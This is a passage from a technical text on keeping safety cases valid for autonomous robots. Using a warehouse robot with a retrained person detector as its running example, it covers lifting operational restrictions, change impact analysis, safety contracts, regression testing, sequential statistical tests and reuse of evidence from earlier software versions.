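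The next week, Waymo paused service at 4 a.m., ahead of a forecast storm, to keep roads clear for emergency crews (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026)). Pausing early gives the cars time to leave the streets. Stopping a fleet before they can do so can itself be dangerous. In April 2026, at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

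A restriction should therefore specify where robots go when they stop. In the cold store, capped robots spend up to five times as long in the aisles, so they meet more people and are more likely to block the door. The operator could allow only one robot inside at a time and mark a waiting area outside.

The operator may also lift a restriction too soon because nothing has gone wrong for a while. Suppose the cold store has 125 encounters with people in a week and the detector still misses 1.2 per cent of them. The chance of a week without a miss is 0.988^125, or about 22 per cent. If the claim in doubt concerns floods, a dry month provides no evidence about it.

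### Conditions for lifting a restriction

The operator should lift a restriction only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The diagnosis explains every failure that led to the restriction.
2. The developer has evidence for the claim under the restricted conditions, or the operator has restored the failed assumption and monitors it.
3. A monitor would now detect the same problem sooner. For C2, this means counting misses separately for each area.
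4. The robots return in stages, and a failure count set in advance brings the restriction back.
5. The safety engineer who owns the claim record approves the change. If a regulator imposed the restriction, the regulator has to agree too.

Waymo returned to San Antonio in stages. Its cars first drove there for a few weeks without customers, then took passengers again in September (CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026)). On 14 October, the company opened the service to everyone (KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026)). Waymo told KSAT that it had updated the software to detect floodwater better and audited flood-prone areas (*Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive* (2026)). These changes are sensible, but Waymo's description of them doesn't show that they work. More useful evidence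 would be how many flooded roads the updated cars had met, in tests or in service, and how many they had entered.

By October, Waymo said it had fixed the issues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The San Francisco storm came a month later. The recall was about cars that didn't stop, and at least some of the cars stranded in the storm had stopped, so they don't prove that the repair failed. But the claims that cars avoid deep water and that they don't block the road need separate evidence.

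In the warehouse, the detector keeps running under the cap, and M3 keeps logging misses that can no longer affect the robot's speed. The developer can use these data to find further problems but not to justify lifting the cap, which requires evidence gathered at normal speed, as in the first stage of deployment.

Until then, staff may be tempted to raise the cap to 0.4 m/s and later to 0.5 m/s, the practical drift that Denney and Pai describe. The operator should log the robots' speed in the cold store and set a date to review the restriction.

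Replacing the coats would restore A2 but would not be enough to lift the cap, because there is still little evidence for C2 in dim light. The operator would also have to install brighter lamps, to match the conditions in which the developer collected most of E1, and check for any other differences. If the workers need their hooded coats to keep warm, the cap has to stay until the developer has changed the detector and tested the new version.

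## Tracing a software or model update to the claims it affects

The cold-store workers need their hooded coats, so the developer retrains detector 1.0 on images from the cold store to produce detector 1.1. The developer needs to retest more than C2, because the detector shares its *image encoder* with the picking policy. An encoder is the first part of a neural network, which turns an image into a list of numbers for the later parts to use. Retraining changed the encoder, so the picking policy now receives different numbers for the same image, although nobody edited the arm's software.

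Engineers use *change impact analysis* to find the claims and evidence that a change may have invalidated. If they miss an affected claim, the robot operates under a safety case whose evidence no longer describes it. Marking too many claims makes them repeat tests unnecessarily, and collecting the encounters in E1 alone took six weeks.

### Kelly and McDermid's method

Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York set out a method in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, after discussing the problem with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. It has five steps:

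1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case, such as a design change, a new regulation or a surprise in operation.
2. Find the elements of the GSN diagram that the challenge touches directly. These are always requirements, evidence or context, which includes assumptions.
3. Follow the links from these elements to everything the damage may reach.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
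5. Make the repair, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

Their example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, which must respond within 5 seconds. Two separate arguments support the claim that it does. An analysis of the code puts the longest possible response time at 2.7 seconds, and the longest response time in tests was 2.4 seconds. After the safety case has been accepted, engineers discover a flaw in the tool that analysed the code.

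The engineers mark the analysis results, then the claim about the longest path through the code, then the claim of 2.7 seconds. They can stop at the 5-second claim because the tests still support it with 2.6 seconds to spare. The argument is now weaker, though, because tests show only the longest response that anyone happened to trigger, and the code analysis was meant to rule out longer ones. Kelly and McDermid therefore consider whether the engineers should accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair, replace the damaged part with a different argument, or rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. They judge the last option the most effective here. If the rerun gives 2.9 seconds, the engineers update the 2.7-second claim, and the 5-second claim still holds.

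When a claim loses its support, engineers can weaken the claim, narrow the conditions it covers, find new evidence, or change the system, as the warehouse developer did by retraining the detector. Any repair can damage another part of the argument, so it has to go through the same analysis as the original problem.

### The trace as an algorithm

The middle part of the method works like a graph search. The nodes are claims, assumptions and pieces of evidence, and a link runs from *x* to *y* if *y* relies on *x*.

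1. List the elements that the change touches directly, and mark each one as in doubt.
2. Pick a marked element *x* whose links nobody has followed yet.
3. For each element *y* that relies on *x*, ask whether *y* would still have enough support without any of the marked elements.
4. If it would, leave *y* unmarked and write the reason beside the link. If it would not, or if nobody can tell, mark *y*.
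5. Repeat from step 2 until there are no more links to follow.
6. Choose a repair for the marked elements, then run the procedure again with the repair as the change.

Each pass follows a link at most once, so a safety case with 300 links needs at most 300 judgements. The question in step 3 covers all the marked elements together because damage can accumulate. Suppose the reactor engineers later find that the clock in their test equipment ran slow. They mark the test results and reach the 5-second claim again. They had left the claim unmarked the first time because those tests supported it, and now it has no support.

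Two further rules follow from the meaning of GSN. Changing an assumption calls into question everything below the point where it is attached. If engineers reword a claim, they have to check what is below it as well as what is above it, because evidence for the old wording may not support the new wording.

Software can list the links, but engineers have to make the judgement in step 4. Kelly and McDermid call the list deliberately pessimistic because it contains everything the change could affect. They recommend that engineers record each decision that a change has no effect, along with the reason, so that others can check it later. They built these rules into a software tool and concluded that anything beyond a trivial example needs one. However, a study by Nair and colleagues, cited in *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots* (Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi,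 2019), found that developers mostly managed the effects of change by hand, using tables that match requirements to evidence.

The search can find only links that someone recorded. GSN diagrams leave out some links by design, such as those between one piece of evidence and another. For example, engineers may calculate the probability of an accident from a separate table of component failures. If the table changes, the calculation is out of date, but no arrow in the diagram connects them. Kelly and McDermid tell engineers to work out these effects before they start on the diagram.

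### Contracts at the interface

If a trace never stopped, every update would mark the whole safety case as affected. It can stop, for example, at a *safety contract*, which states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold.

In the warehouse, the speed controller's contract could be that if it receives a slow-down command in the agreed form, the robot reaches 0.3 m/s within 1.5 seconds. The braking tests in E3 support this guarantee. They began when the command arrived, so their results don't depend on which detector sent it. If detector 1.1 sends the same command, the engineers can keep E3.

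Zheng and colleagues propose this approach for robots that contain large neural networks. If an updated component still meets its contract, engineers may need to recheck only that component, but if the interface itself changes, several claims that depend on it may no longer hold. Zheng and colleagues also want the contract to cover the meaning of the data, including units, coordinates and uncertainty, which is important for retrained networks. Suppose the detector sent a confidence score instead of a command, and the speed controller slowed the robot whenever the score exceeded 0.5. After retraining, the scores might be lower for the same people. The message format would be the same, but the robot would slow down less often. Zheng and colleagues offer a research agenda and have not shown how often a real update would still meet its contract.

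Gleirscher and colleagues apply a much stricter condition to a model of a mobile robot. They start with an abstract model and add detail in two steps, ending with path planning and emergency braking. At each step, a proof assistant checks that the new model *refines* the old one, meaning that it does only what the old model allows. Any proof that the old model never enters an unsafe state then applies to the new one too. Engineers can reuse the proof without a judgement call, provided the model describes the real robot. The method would not help with detector 1.1, because the developer retrained it to respond differently and nobody has a model of the old network that states all its permitted responses.

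### Independent safeguards and spare margin

A safeguard that works regardless of what the updated component does, such as the limiter in C3, can also stop the damage from spreading. But the safeguard has to be independent in practice. If the limiter ran on the same computer as the encoder, a slower encoder could delay the limiter's checks.

Spare margin is a third place to stop tracing a change. Kelly and McDermid compare it to a car's "crumple zone". If a safety case allows a hazard once in a million years and the analysis predicts it once in 10 million, the prediction can get ten times worse before the claim fails.

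Jaradat and Bate (2017), in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, start from a *fault tree*, a diagram for calculating the probability of an accident from the failures that lead to it. The design sets a limit on the probability of each failure. They use the margin between this limit and the failure's current probability to accommodate a change without a major redesign, and write contracts that specify what engineers should recheck. They demonstrate the technique on an aircraft's wheel brakes.

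The same idea works for a simple case in the warehouse. Suppose the safety case allows a robot to hit someone at most once in 100 million encounters. A collision requires the camera to miss the person and the scanner to fail as well. If the camera misses 1 person in 1,000 and the scanner fails 5 times in a million, and the two are independent, the probability is

0.001 × 0.000005 = 0.000000005

or 1 in 200 million. This is half of what the safety case allows, so the camera's miss rate could double before the collision claim failed. C2 would already be false by then, but the damage would stop at C2. In the cold store, where the camera missed 1.2 per cent of people, the result is about 1 in 17 million, six times the limit.

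The calculation depends heavily on the two sensors failing independently. Suppose the scanner also misses 1 in 1,000 of the people the camera misses, perhaps because both have trouble detecting dark cloth. The probability of a collision is then 1 in a million, or 100 times the limit. An update could eliminate the margin by making both sensors miss the same people, even if each sensor's average miss rate stayed the same.

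Jaradat developed the approach in two theses. The first, *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts* (2015), attaches contracts to the parts of a safety case to highlight those that a change affects. It also estimates how much change each part of the system can tolerate, so that engineers can prepare for the most sensitive parts. The second, *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (2018), adds a check that compares field data with the contracts' thresholds during operation. In it, Jaradat concludes that contracts are a promising aid to maintenance, but describes this finding as preliminary.

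Wheel brakes are also a favourable example because engineers can use the records of similar parts to estimate how often a valve or sensor fails, and a new valve of the same type should behave much like the old one. A retrained detector's miss rate is unknown until someone tests it, so until then engineers can't calculate how much of the margin the update has used.

### Why retraining weakens the trace

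An engineer who fixes ordinary software for one situation can often show that the code for other situations hasn't changed. A neural network uses the same internal numbers, called *weights*, for every image, so training it on one kind of image can change its response to any other kind.

A detector with only two weights can show this. It scores each image from 0 to 1 on how much of a dark upright shape it finds, and from 0 to 1 on how much of a bright vest. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and reports a person if the total is at least 0.5. Before retraining, the weights are 0.2 for dark shapes and 1.0 for bright vests. The new images contain workers in dark coats, which raises the dark-shape weight to 0.8. They also contain bright plastic curtains, which are not people, and this lowers the bright-vest weight to 0.8.

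| Person in the image | Dark shape | Bright vest | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, in a dark coat | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 (missed) | 0.80 |
| Standing, in a bright vest | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kneeling, in a bright vest | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.48 (missed) |

The update fixes the intended fault, but the detector now misses kneeling workers, even though the new images contained none. An engineer could have predicted this in a detector with two weights. Real networks have far too many weights for that, and Picardi and colleagues point out that even a small change to the training data can affect the network unpredictably. Developers usually mix the old images with the new ones so that the network doesn't lose what it had learned. This makes new faults less likely but doesn't rule them out.

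When an update changes a network's weights, the trace therefore can't be limited to the situations that the developer intended to change. The cautious rule is to mark every piece of evidence that came from the network's behaviour. This includes evidence from the other aisles, even if the new images came only from the cold store. If the update changed only the map of the cold store, the evidence from the other aisles would still stand.

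Sharing adds a second problem, because a component's record may omit the shared file. The detector and the picking policy have separate files, but both use the encoder, which is stored in a third. Retraining changed the detector's file and the encoder's, but the policy's file still has its old fingerprint. If the policy's record lists only that file, an engineer who compares fingerprints will conclude that the policy has not changed, even though its encoder has. Each record should list every file that the component uses when it runs.

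Engineers can look for links missing from the diagram by feeding the same recorded images to the old and new software and comparing the output of every component. If the arm's proposed movements differ, the update affected the picking policy. Matching movements don't rule out a link, because the recordings may not include an image that would reveal it.

An update can also affect claims through the monitors. The failure detector *SAFE*, for example, takes the policy's internal activations as input. If the warehouse used *SAFE*, a new encoder would change those activations, and the alarm threshold engineers had set with the old encoder might be wrong.

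### One network for the whole robot

A vision-language-action model takes the sharing much further, because a single network turns images and instructions directly into movements. Suppose one such network both drove the warehouse robot and moved its arm. The safety case diagram could still show the claims about slowing near people, keeping to the aisles and handling goods as separate branches, but they would all depend on the same weights. After any retraining, the algorithm would mark the evidence in every branch.

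Contracts would be little help inside such a network. The developer can specify what a detector must send to a speed controller because the message has an agreed meaning, but the numbers that pass between the layers of a single network have none, and retraining can change how later layers use them. Engineers therefore have nowhere inside the network to check that one part still does what another part needs.

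C1 and C3 would still hold after the update, because the scanner and the limiter are outside the network. A developer who plans frequent updates therefore has a strong reason to base as many claims as possible on safeguards like these. Some claims can't be based on them because they depend on understanding the scene. A limiter can enforce a maximum reach without that understanding, but it can't detect that a box is too fragile to put under another one.

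Zheng and colleagues recommend an alternative in which the large network does not control the robot directly. The network would produce an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of people and their positions, and other software would plan from it. Engineers could then write a contract for the description and test the network and the planner separately. This design would limit how far an update's effects spread, but the planner would still fail to account for a pedestrian missing from the description. The robot may also perform less well, since the planner can use only what the description contains.

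With a single network, monthly retraining would also make each version out of date before a six-week test like E1 was complete.

### Effort in proportion to the change

Under current practice, a retrained network needs a complete new assessment. For a network assessed with AMLAS, this means repeating all six stages. Picardi and colleagues propose *transfer assurance*, which aims to match the effort to the size of the change. The name comes from transfer learning, in which a developer keeps, or *freezes*, most of a trained network and retrains only some of its layers. Transfer assurance would likewise keep part of the safety argument and renew the rest.

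The process has three stages. During initial development, engineers build the network, its safety case, and monitors for the conditions that would invalidate the safety case. The second stage begins when a monitor raises an alarm or the developer wants an improvement. Engineers then assess how the change affects the safety case. A restriction may be enough. If the network has to change, they plan the retraining and the new safety work together, so that they can retrain in a way that reduces what they have to check. In the last stage, they retrain the network, repeat the necessary parts of AMLAS, and update the monitors.

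For detector 1.1, the developer could probably keep the first two AMLAS stages, because the detector has the same job and the same permitted miss rate. In the third stage, only the cold-store images and their labels would need a new justification, but the developer would have to check that the combined data set is still balanced. The developer would have to repeat the last two stages, which test the finished network, first on the verification data and then on the robot. Even retraining only the final layer could change every output, so the old test results would not describe the new detector.

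Freezing the encoder would be more useful for the arm, because the picking policy would receive exactly the same numbers as before and the evidence for it would remain valid. But the old encoder may not pick up the details that distinguish a hooded worker from a dark shelf, in which case retraining the final layers wouldn't fix the fault.

Picardi and colleagues illustrate the process with short examples but didn't test it on a real update. They say they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a network that learns in steps, although partial reassessment is the main benefit the idea promises. They also report that no guidance exists on when to gather new data, relabel old data or restrict the system instead. They argue convincingly that a complete reassessment after every retraining is too expensive, but they give no evidence that a smaller one would be safe.

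### Regenerating the argument automatically

Software can do some of this tracing for components that engineers can model mathematically. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a tool for the robot that patrols a nuclear store. They describe the robot in the language of PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a model. A separate file lists the properties the robot should have, including the probability that it completes its patrol. Whenever an engineer saves the property file, the tool reruns PRISM and writes a new GSN argument with one claim per property, each linked to its formula and result.

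Rerunning the properties can reveal that changing one number in the model affects the mission, even if an engineer might consider the change minor. The robot starts with a full battery, uses 20 per cent of it on each move at normal speed, and aborts if it has less than 30 per cent before it has finished. It reaches the last of its four waypoints with 40 per cent left and completes the patrol. If an older battery lost 25 per cent per move, the robot would arrive there with 25 per cent and abort.

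The tool can't check whether a formula expresses the claim beside it. One property in the paper is supposed to guarantee that the robot always slows down when it meets a warning level of radiation. As printed, the formula instead requires that the robot, with probability 1, will at some point meet that level while in its slower mode. In the printed model, a move leads to warning-level radiation only about 8 per cent of the time, and a patrol has at most four moves, so more than 70 per cent of patrols never meet it. The formula would therefore be false even for a robot that slows down every time. Regenerating the argument would keep it consistent with the formula but would not correct this error.

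The demonstration keeps an argument consistent with the results of an analysis, which is one part of the problem. Abeywickrama and colleagues still manually link the results of their second verification tool and add the notes about monitors and renewal costs. They leave automated change impact analysis and learned components to future work. The inspection robot is an illustrative scenario, so the results describe the model and not a machine in a real store.

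### The trace of detector 1.1

The warehouse engineers start with the update's files. The update replaces the detector and the shared encoder, and the developer also wants to add dark hooded coats to the clothing list in A2. The engineers mark these three elements and follow the links from them to the affected claims.

| Element | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E1, encounters in normal work | They tested detector 1.0, and nobody wore a hooded coat | In doubt |
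| E2, staged encounters | They tested detector 1.0 | In doubt |
| C2.1, the detector sends the command in time | It has lost E1 and E2, and now has to cover hooded coats | In doubt |
| E3 and C2.2, the robot slows down after the command | The command has the same form and meaning, and the brakes are the same | Stands |
| C2, the robot slows down near people | It needs both C2.1 and C2.2 | Revalidate |
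| Success rate of the picking policy | The developer measured it with the old encoder | In doubt |
| C3, the arm stays within its reach | The limiter checks every command, doesn't use the camera and runs on its own controller | Stands |
| C1, the scanner stops the robot before contact | The scanner and the brakes use neither the detector nor the encoder | Untouched |

E1 has two separate problems: it comes from the previous detector, and it contains no evidence about coats. Testing detector 1.1 only on people in coats would not show that it still finds everyone else. The doubt about dim light also remains.

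Claim C3 still holds, but the engineers have to write down why. The trace runs from the encoder through the picking policy to the limiter. It stops there only because the limiter would block a bad command from any policy. The engineers confirm that the limiter's file has the same fingerprint as before and that its controller is separate from the computer that runs the encoder. C1 needs no such judgement, because no link leads from anything that changed to C1.

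The picking policy's success rate isn't a safety claim, so a lower rate doesn't invalidate any claim. But a worse policy might drop more boxes in aisles where people work. If the original hazard analysis treated dropped boxes as harmless because they were rare, the safety case relied on the policy's performance as an unstated assumption. The engineers would need to write a claim about dropped boxes. Alternatively, the developer could give the policy its own copy of the old encoder. This would take more memory and computing time, but it would remove the policy from the trace, and future detector updates would no longer affect the policy.

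The trace also determines where the new detector can run. Detector 1.0 still has good evidence outside the cold store. If the developer installed detector 1.1 on every robot now, C2 would be in doubt in every aisle, and the operator would have to extend the speed cap to the whole warehouse. The robots therefore keep detector 1.0, with the speed cap in the cold store, until the developer has renewed the evidence for C2.

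## Revalidating the affected claims and releasing the update

Before detector 1.1 can control a robot's speed, the developer has to test whether it detects the workers in hooded coats whom detector 1.0 missed and, separately, whether it still detects everyone else. The developer needs both tests because retraining can fix one fault and introduce another.

### Testing the repair

The quickest test is to run detector 1.1 on the images from the 29 encounters in which detector 1.0 missed someone in a hooded coat. Six of these encounters happened in normal work and 23 in the staged trials. Finding all 29 people would be encouraging but weak evidence, because the developer retrained the detector on many of these images.

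The developer therefore repeats the first stage of deployment in the cold store, with a driver steering at normal speed and detector 1.1 running in what *CUBICS* calls *shadow mode*. The developer also left some cold-store workers out of the training images, so the test includes people the detector was not trained on.

The number of encounters needed depends on what the developer wants to show. As in the staged trials, a detector with a miss rate as high as detector 1.0's would usually miss someone in 250 encounters, so 250 encounters without a miss are good evidence of an improvement. They are poor evidence for C2, because a detector that misses 1 person in 200 would be a clear improvement but would still miss five times as many people as C2 allows.

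To support C2, the developer needs about 3,000 clean encounters, which take six months to collect in the cold store. The speed cap stays in place for the other robots. Detector 1.1 misses nobody in these encounters, which take place at about 110 lux, so they also remove the doubt about dim light in the cold store.

### Comparing the versions case by case

Engineers run detector 1.1 on the recordings of the 3,000 encounters in E1 to check whether anything else has become worse. Replay is a fair test here because a driver controlled the robot during the recordings, so the robot's path and speed, and therefore the images, did not depend on the detector.

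| | Detector 1.1 finds the person | Detector 1.1 misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1.0 found the person | 2,998 | 2 |
| Detector 1.0 missed the person | 0 | 0 |

The two encounters in the top right are *regressions*, errors that the new version makes where the old one was right. Engineers have to compare the versions encounter by encounter to find every regression. If each version had missed three people, the totals would match, but the new version might have missed three people whom the old one found.

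Two regressions are not enough to show that detector 1.1 is worse overall. If the old and new versions were equally good, each changed result would be equally likely to favour either version, so both results would favour the old one a quarter of the time.

Both missed workers were kneeling in bright vests. The engineers then compare how quickly each version sent its slow-down command. In the other 39 encounters with kneeling workers, detector 1.1 sent the command in time, but in 31 of them it did so at least 0.2 seconds later than detector 1.0. There was no such delay for standing workers. The retraining has apparently made the detector worse at recognising kneeling people, and a pass-or-fail count would have shown only two isolated misses.

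### What two misses do to the claim

C2 sets a fixed limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, so the developer also has to calculate what the 3,000 replayed encounters support. The 95 per cent upper limit is the miss rate at which two or fewer misses would occur only 5 per cent of the time. If λ is the average number of misses at that rate, then for rare, independent misses

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05

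The three terms in brackets stand for zero, one and two misses. The solution is λ ≈ 6.3, so the upper limit is 6.3/3,000, or 0.21 per cent, which is twice what C2 allows.

| Misses | λ | Upper limit after 3,000 encounters | Encounters needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.16% | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.26% | 7,750 |

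After this result, the developer no longer has enough evidence that C2 is true outside the cold store. The result does not show that C2 is false, because two misses in 3,000, or 1 in 1,500, is within the limit.

Combining both tests would overrepresent the cold store, which supplies half of the 6,000 test encounters but accounts for only 2.5 per cent of encounters in normal work. The combined result of two misses gives an upper limit of 0.105 per cent, which is almost low enough, but that limit doesn't apply to the warehouse's normal mix of encounters.

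The table also assumes that misses are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop that assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and find that confidence in a system is very sensitive to failures, and that each further failure requires significantly more testing. For tests without failures, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), by the same researchers, derives limits that account for an assessor's doubts about independence.

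### Four ways forward

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use detector 1.1 only in the cold store | The evidence already supports it there | Each robot has to switch detectors at the door |
| Retrain again, with more images of kneeling workers | One detector could eventually serve the whole warehouse | The result is a third version, which needs both tests again |
| Test detector 1.1 further in the main aisles | It needs no new software | It probably fails, and kneeling workers stay at risk if it passes |
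| Run both detectors and slow down if either reports a person | A person has to escape both detectors | It needs a bigger computer and causes more unnecessary slowdowns |

Further testing is the weakest choice because detector 1.1 would have to complete another 3,300 encounters without a miss to reach 6,300. If its true miss rate is the observed 1 in 1,500, the chance of that is e^(−2.2), or 11 per cent.

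*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines a similar request, in which a company blames a fatal crash on bad luck and asks to keep testing the same vehicle. That scenario assumes there is no evidence of a design fault. In the warehouse, the delayed commands point to one, so the developer has little reason to blame luck.

The developer decides to use detector 1.1 in the cold store and to retrain for the main aisles. The replay tests for the next version will take hours instead of months, although a recorded test loses value each time the developer tunes a detector to it.

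The split requires new entries in the record for C2. The evidence for detector 1.0 is still valid in the main aisles, provided workers leave their hooded coats at the cold-store door. The evidence for detector 1.1 covers only people wearing those coats, so anyone entering the cold store has to put one on. The robots also have to stay at 0.3 m/s in the doorway until the right detector is running, and engineers have to test the switch between detectors.

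### Why extending a test breaks it

If the developer had extended the test to 6,300 encounters, reading the upper limit from the table would have been a mistake, even if the detector had missed nobody else. Each row of the table assumes that the developer chose the number of encounters before seeing any results.

Extending the test after a miss raises the chance of wrongly passing a detector. Suppose the developer starts with 3,000 encounters, extends the test to 4,740 after one miss and to 6,300 after two, and gives up after a third. A detector that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000 should pass at most 5 per cent of the time. Under this plan, it passes 5 per cent of the time after 3,000 encounters, another 2.6 per cent after 4,740 and another 1.8 per cent after 6,300, for a total of 9.4 per cent. With unlimited extensions, it would eventually pass.

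Restarting the count after each miss is even worse. If the developer waits for 3,000 encounters in a row without a miss, the same detector passes after about 19,000 encounters on average.

A *sequential test* avoids the problem by fixing every possible stopping point in advance and dividing the 5 per cent among them. With three stopping points and a third of the allowance for each, the detector passes if it has

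- no misses after 4,100 encounters,
- at most one miss after 6,050, or
- at most two misses after 7,760.

A detector at the limit now has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing across the whole test. Passing without a miss takes 1,100 more encounters than in the fixed test, but a single miss no longer ends the test. A detector that misses 1 person in 2,000, and so meets C2 comfortably, now passes 31 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent in the fixed test.

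### Comparing robot policies with few trials

The picking policy will use the new encoder in the cold store, so the developer also has to check whether the policy still picks as well as before. Replay can't test a policy that controls the arm's movements, so the developer has to run real picks, and staff have to reset the shelf after each one.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for comparisons like this. An evaluator chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 5 per cent, and a maximum number of trials, such as 500 per policy. STEP divides the error allowance evenly over the trials, which gives 0.01 percentage points to each. Before the first trial, a computer works out which pairs of success counts would justify stopping after each trial. It selects pairs that two equally good policies would rarely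 produce, and keeps the total chance of a false result within the allowance for the trials so far. After each pair of trials, the evaluator either declares one policy better or continues. If the trials run out first, the test ends without a decision.

Their experiments show how much the number of trials depends on the difference between the policies:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy with STEP |
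|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after short and long training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with objects nearby more and less often | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different policies | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting an aubergine in a basket, in simulation | 40% and 56% | 131 |
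| Stacking cubes, in simulation | 0% and 3% | 225 |

The range for the first two tasks reflects different limits on the number of trials. The two simulated comparisons used a stricter error rate of 1 per cent. For the carrot tasks, Snyder and colleagues estimate that an evaluator would need to allow for about 500 trials per policy, roughly ten times what is usual in the field.

They also reran Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed number of trials, as simulated results came in. Used this way, it exceeded its permitted error rate, while STEP and two older sequential methods stayed within theirs. STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the older methods. These are strong results for tasks that clearly succeed or fail. Like the calculations for C2, they assume that trials are independent and come from the same mix of conditions.

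For the warehouse arm, about 20 picks with each encoder would reveal a decline from 92 to 56 per cent, but a decline of 8 points could go unnoticed even after 100. As Snyder and colleagues point out, a test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the policies are equal. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how large a decline would matter, for example because the arm would drop more boxes near people, and plan enough trials to detect it.

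### When the old version's record may count

If updates come every few months, the developer has a strong reason to reuse old results. Detector 1.0 missed nobody in E1, and the developer believes that detector 1.1 is an improvement, but still has to decide how much of the old record should count as evidence for the new version.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, gave a formal answer. Their example is a safety system in a nuclear plant that the operator replaces with one thought to be better. An assessor supplies two beliefs:

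- With confidence 1 − α, the old system fails on at most a share *p* of demands.
- With confidence *c*, the new system is no worse than the old one.

Many combinations of failure rates fit these beliefs. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the worst one, an approach called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Before anyone tests the new system, its expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − (*c* − α)(1 − *p*), if *c* is greater than α

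With *p* = 0.001, α = 0.01 and *c* = 0.9, this is 0.11, or one failure in nine demands. The figure is high because the calculation assigns all the remaining doubt to a new system that always fails. Failure-free tests soon rule that out, and after 1,000 of them the worst case falls to 0.00104.

However, further clean tests can never bring it below *p*, or 0.001, because the stated beliefs always allow for the possibility that the old system fails at exactly that rate and the new one is exactly as good. To go lower, the assessor has to say more about the old system, such as how likely it is to be free of faults. That can be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but hardly for a detector that recognises people in images.

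The result also assumes that both systems do the same job in the same surroundings, that the tests are independent and representative, and that the new system passes all of them. The assessor also has to justify *c*, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified it. For ordinary bug fixes, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, because a programmer is more likely to improve the software than to damage it.

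They also warn against using the estimated distribution of the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This is too optimistic, though it looks cautious. In one of their examples, after 100,000 clean tests, it gives an expected failure rate of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 2.6 in 100,000. Clean tests of the new system are evidence against high failure rates, but they don't show that it is as likely as the old system to be exceptionally good.

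*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies the approach to a self-driving car. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. This record and a strong prior belief in the car's design together support 95 per cent confidence that version A is as safe as human drivers. The developer then releases version B.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Fatality-free miles that B needs |
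|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1 per cent adds 19 million miles to the number required. At 80 per cent confidence, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, because the strong belief in A's design does not carry over to B. Past a certain point, more clean miles with A increase the number B needs, because they make it more likely that A is exceptionally safe and therefore more likely that B is worse than A.

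Evidence gathered in one environment also has limited value in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. It assumes 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, and additional winter scenarios add less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

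*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021), written for Dstl, takes a stricter view. It says that tests can support a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software that the claim covers. For learned components, it says that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

The strict view is right for detector 1.1. Retraining can damage responses that the developer didn't mean to change, so a high value of *c* would be hard to defend even without the two regressions. Because of those regressions, the formal results for failure-free testing don't apply. The recordings from E1 remain useful because replaying them produces new results for the new detector, but the old results do not count towards its 3,000 encounters.

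Running both detectors together would be an exception. If the robot slows down whenever either detector reports a person, the pair can miss a person only when detector 1.0 does too. Detector 1.0's clean record then applies to the pair, provided the computer still sends each command in time. Littlewood and colleagues likewise consider an added check one of the better reasons to be confident that a new system is no worse than the old one.

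### Simulation and proofs

Engineers can use a simulator where replay doesn't work, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator's model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that makes a car brake. If no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out which, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users would have reacted, and they may still be unable to tell.

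For the warehouse robot, engineers can use a simulator to search for situations where the detector fails, such as when a worker is kneeling at the end of an aisle, and then stage the worst cases with real people. Simulated encounters should not count towards the 3,000 unless the developer has shown that the detector misses the same people in simulation as in reality.

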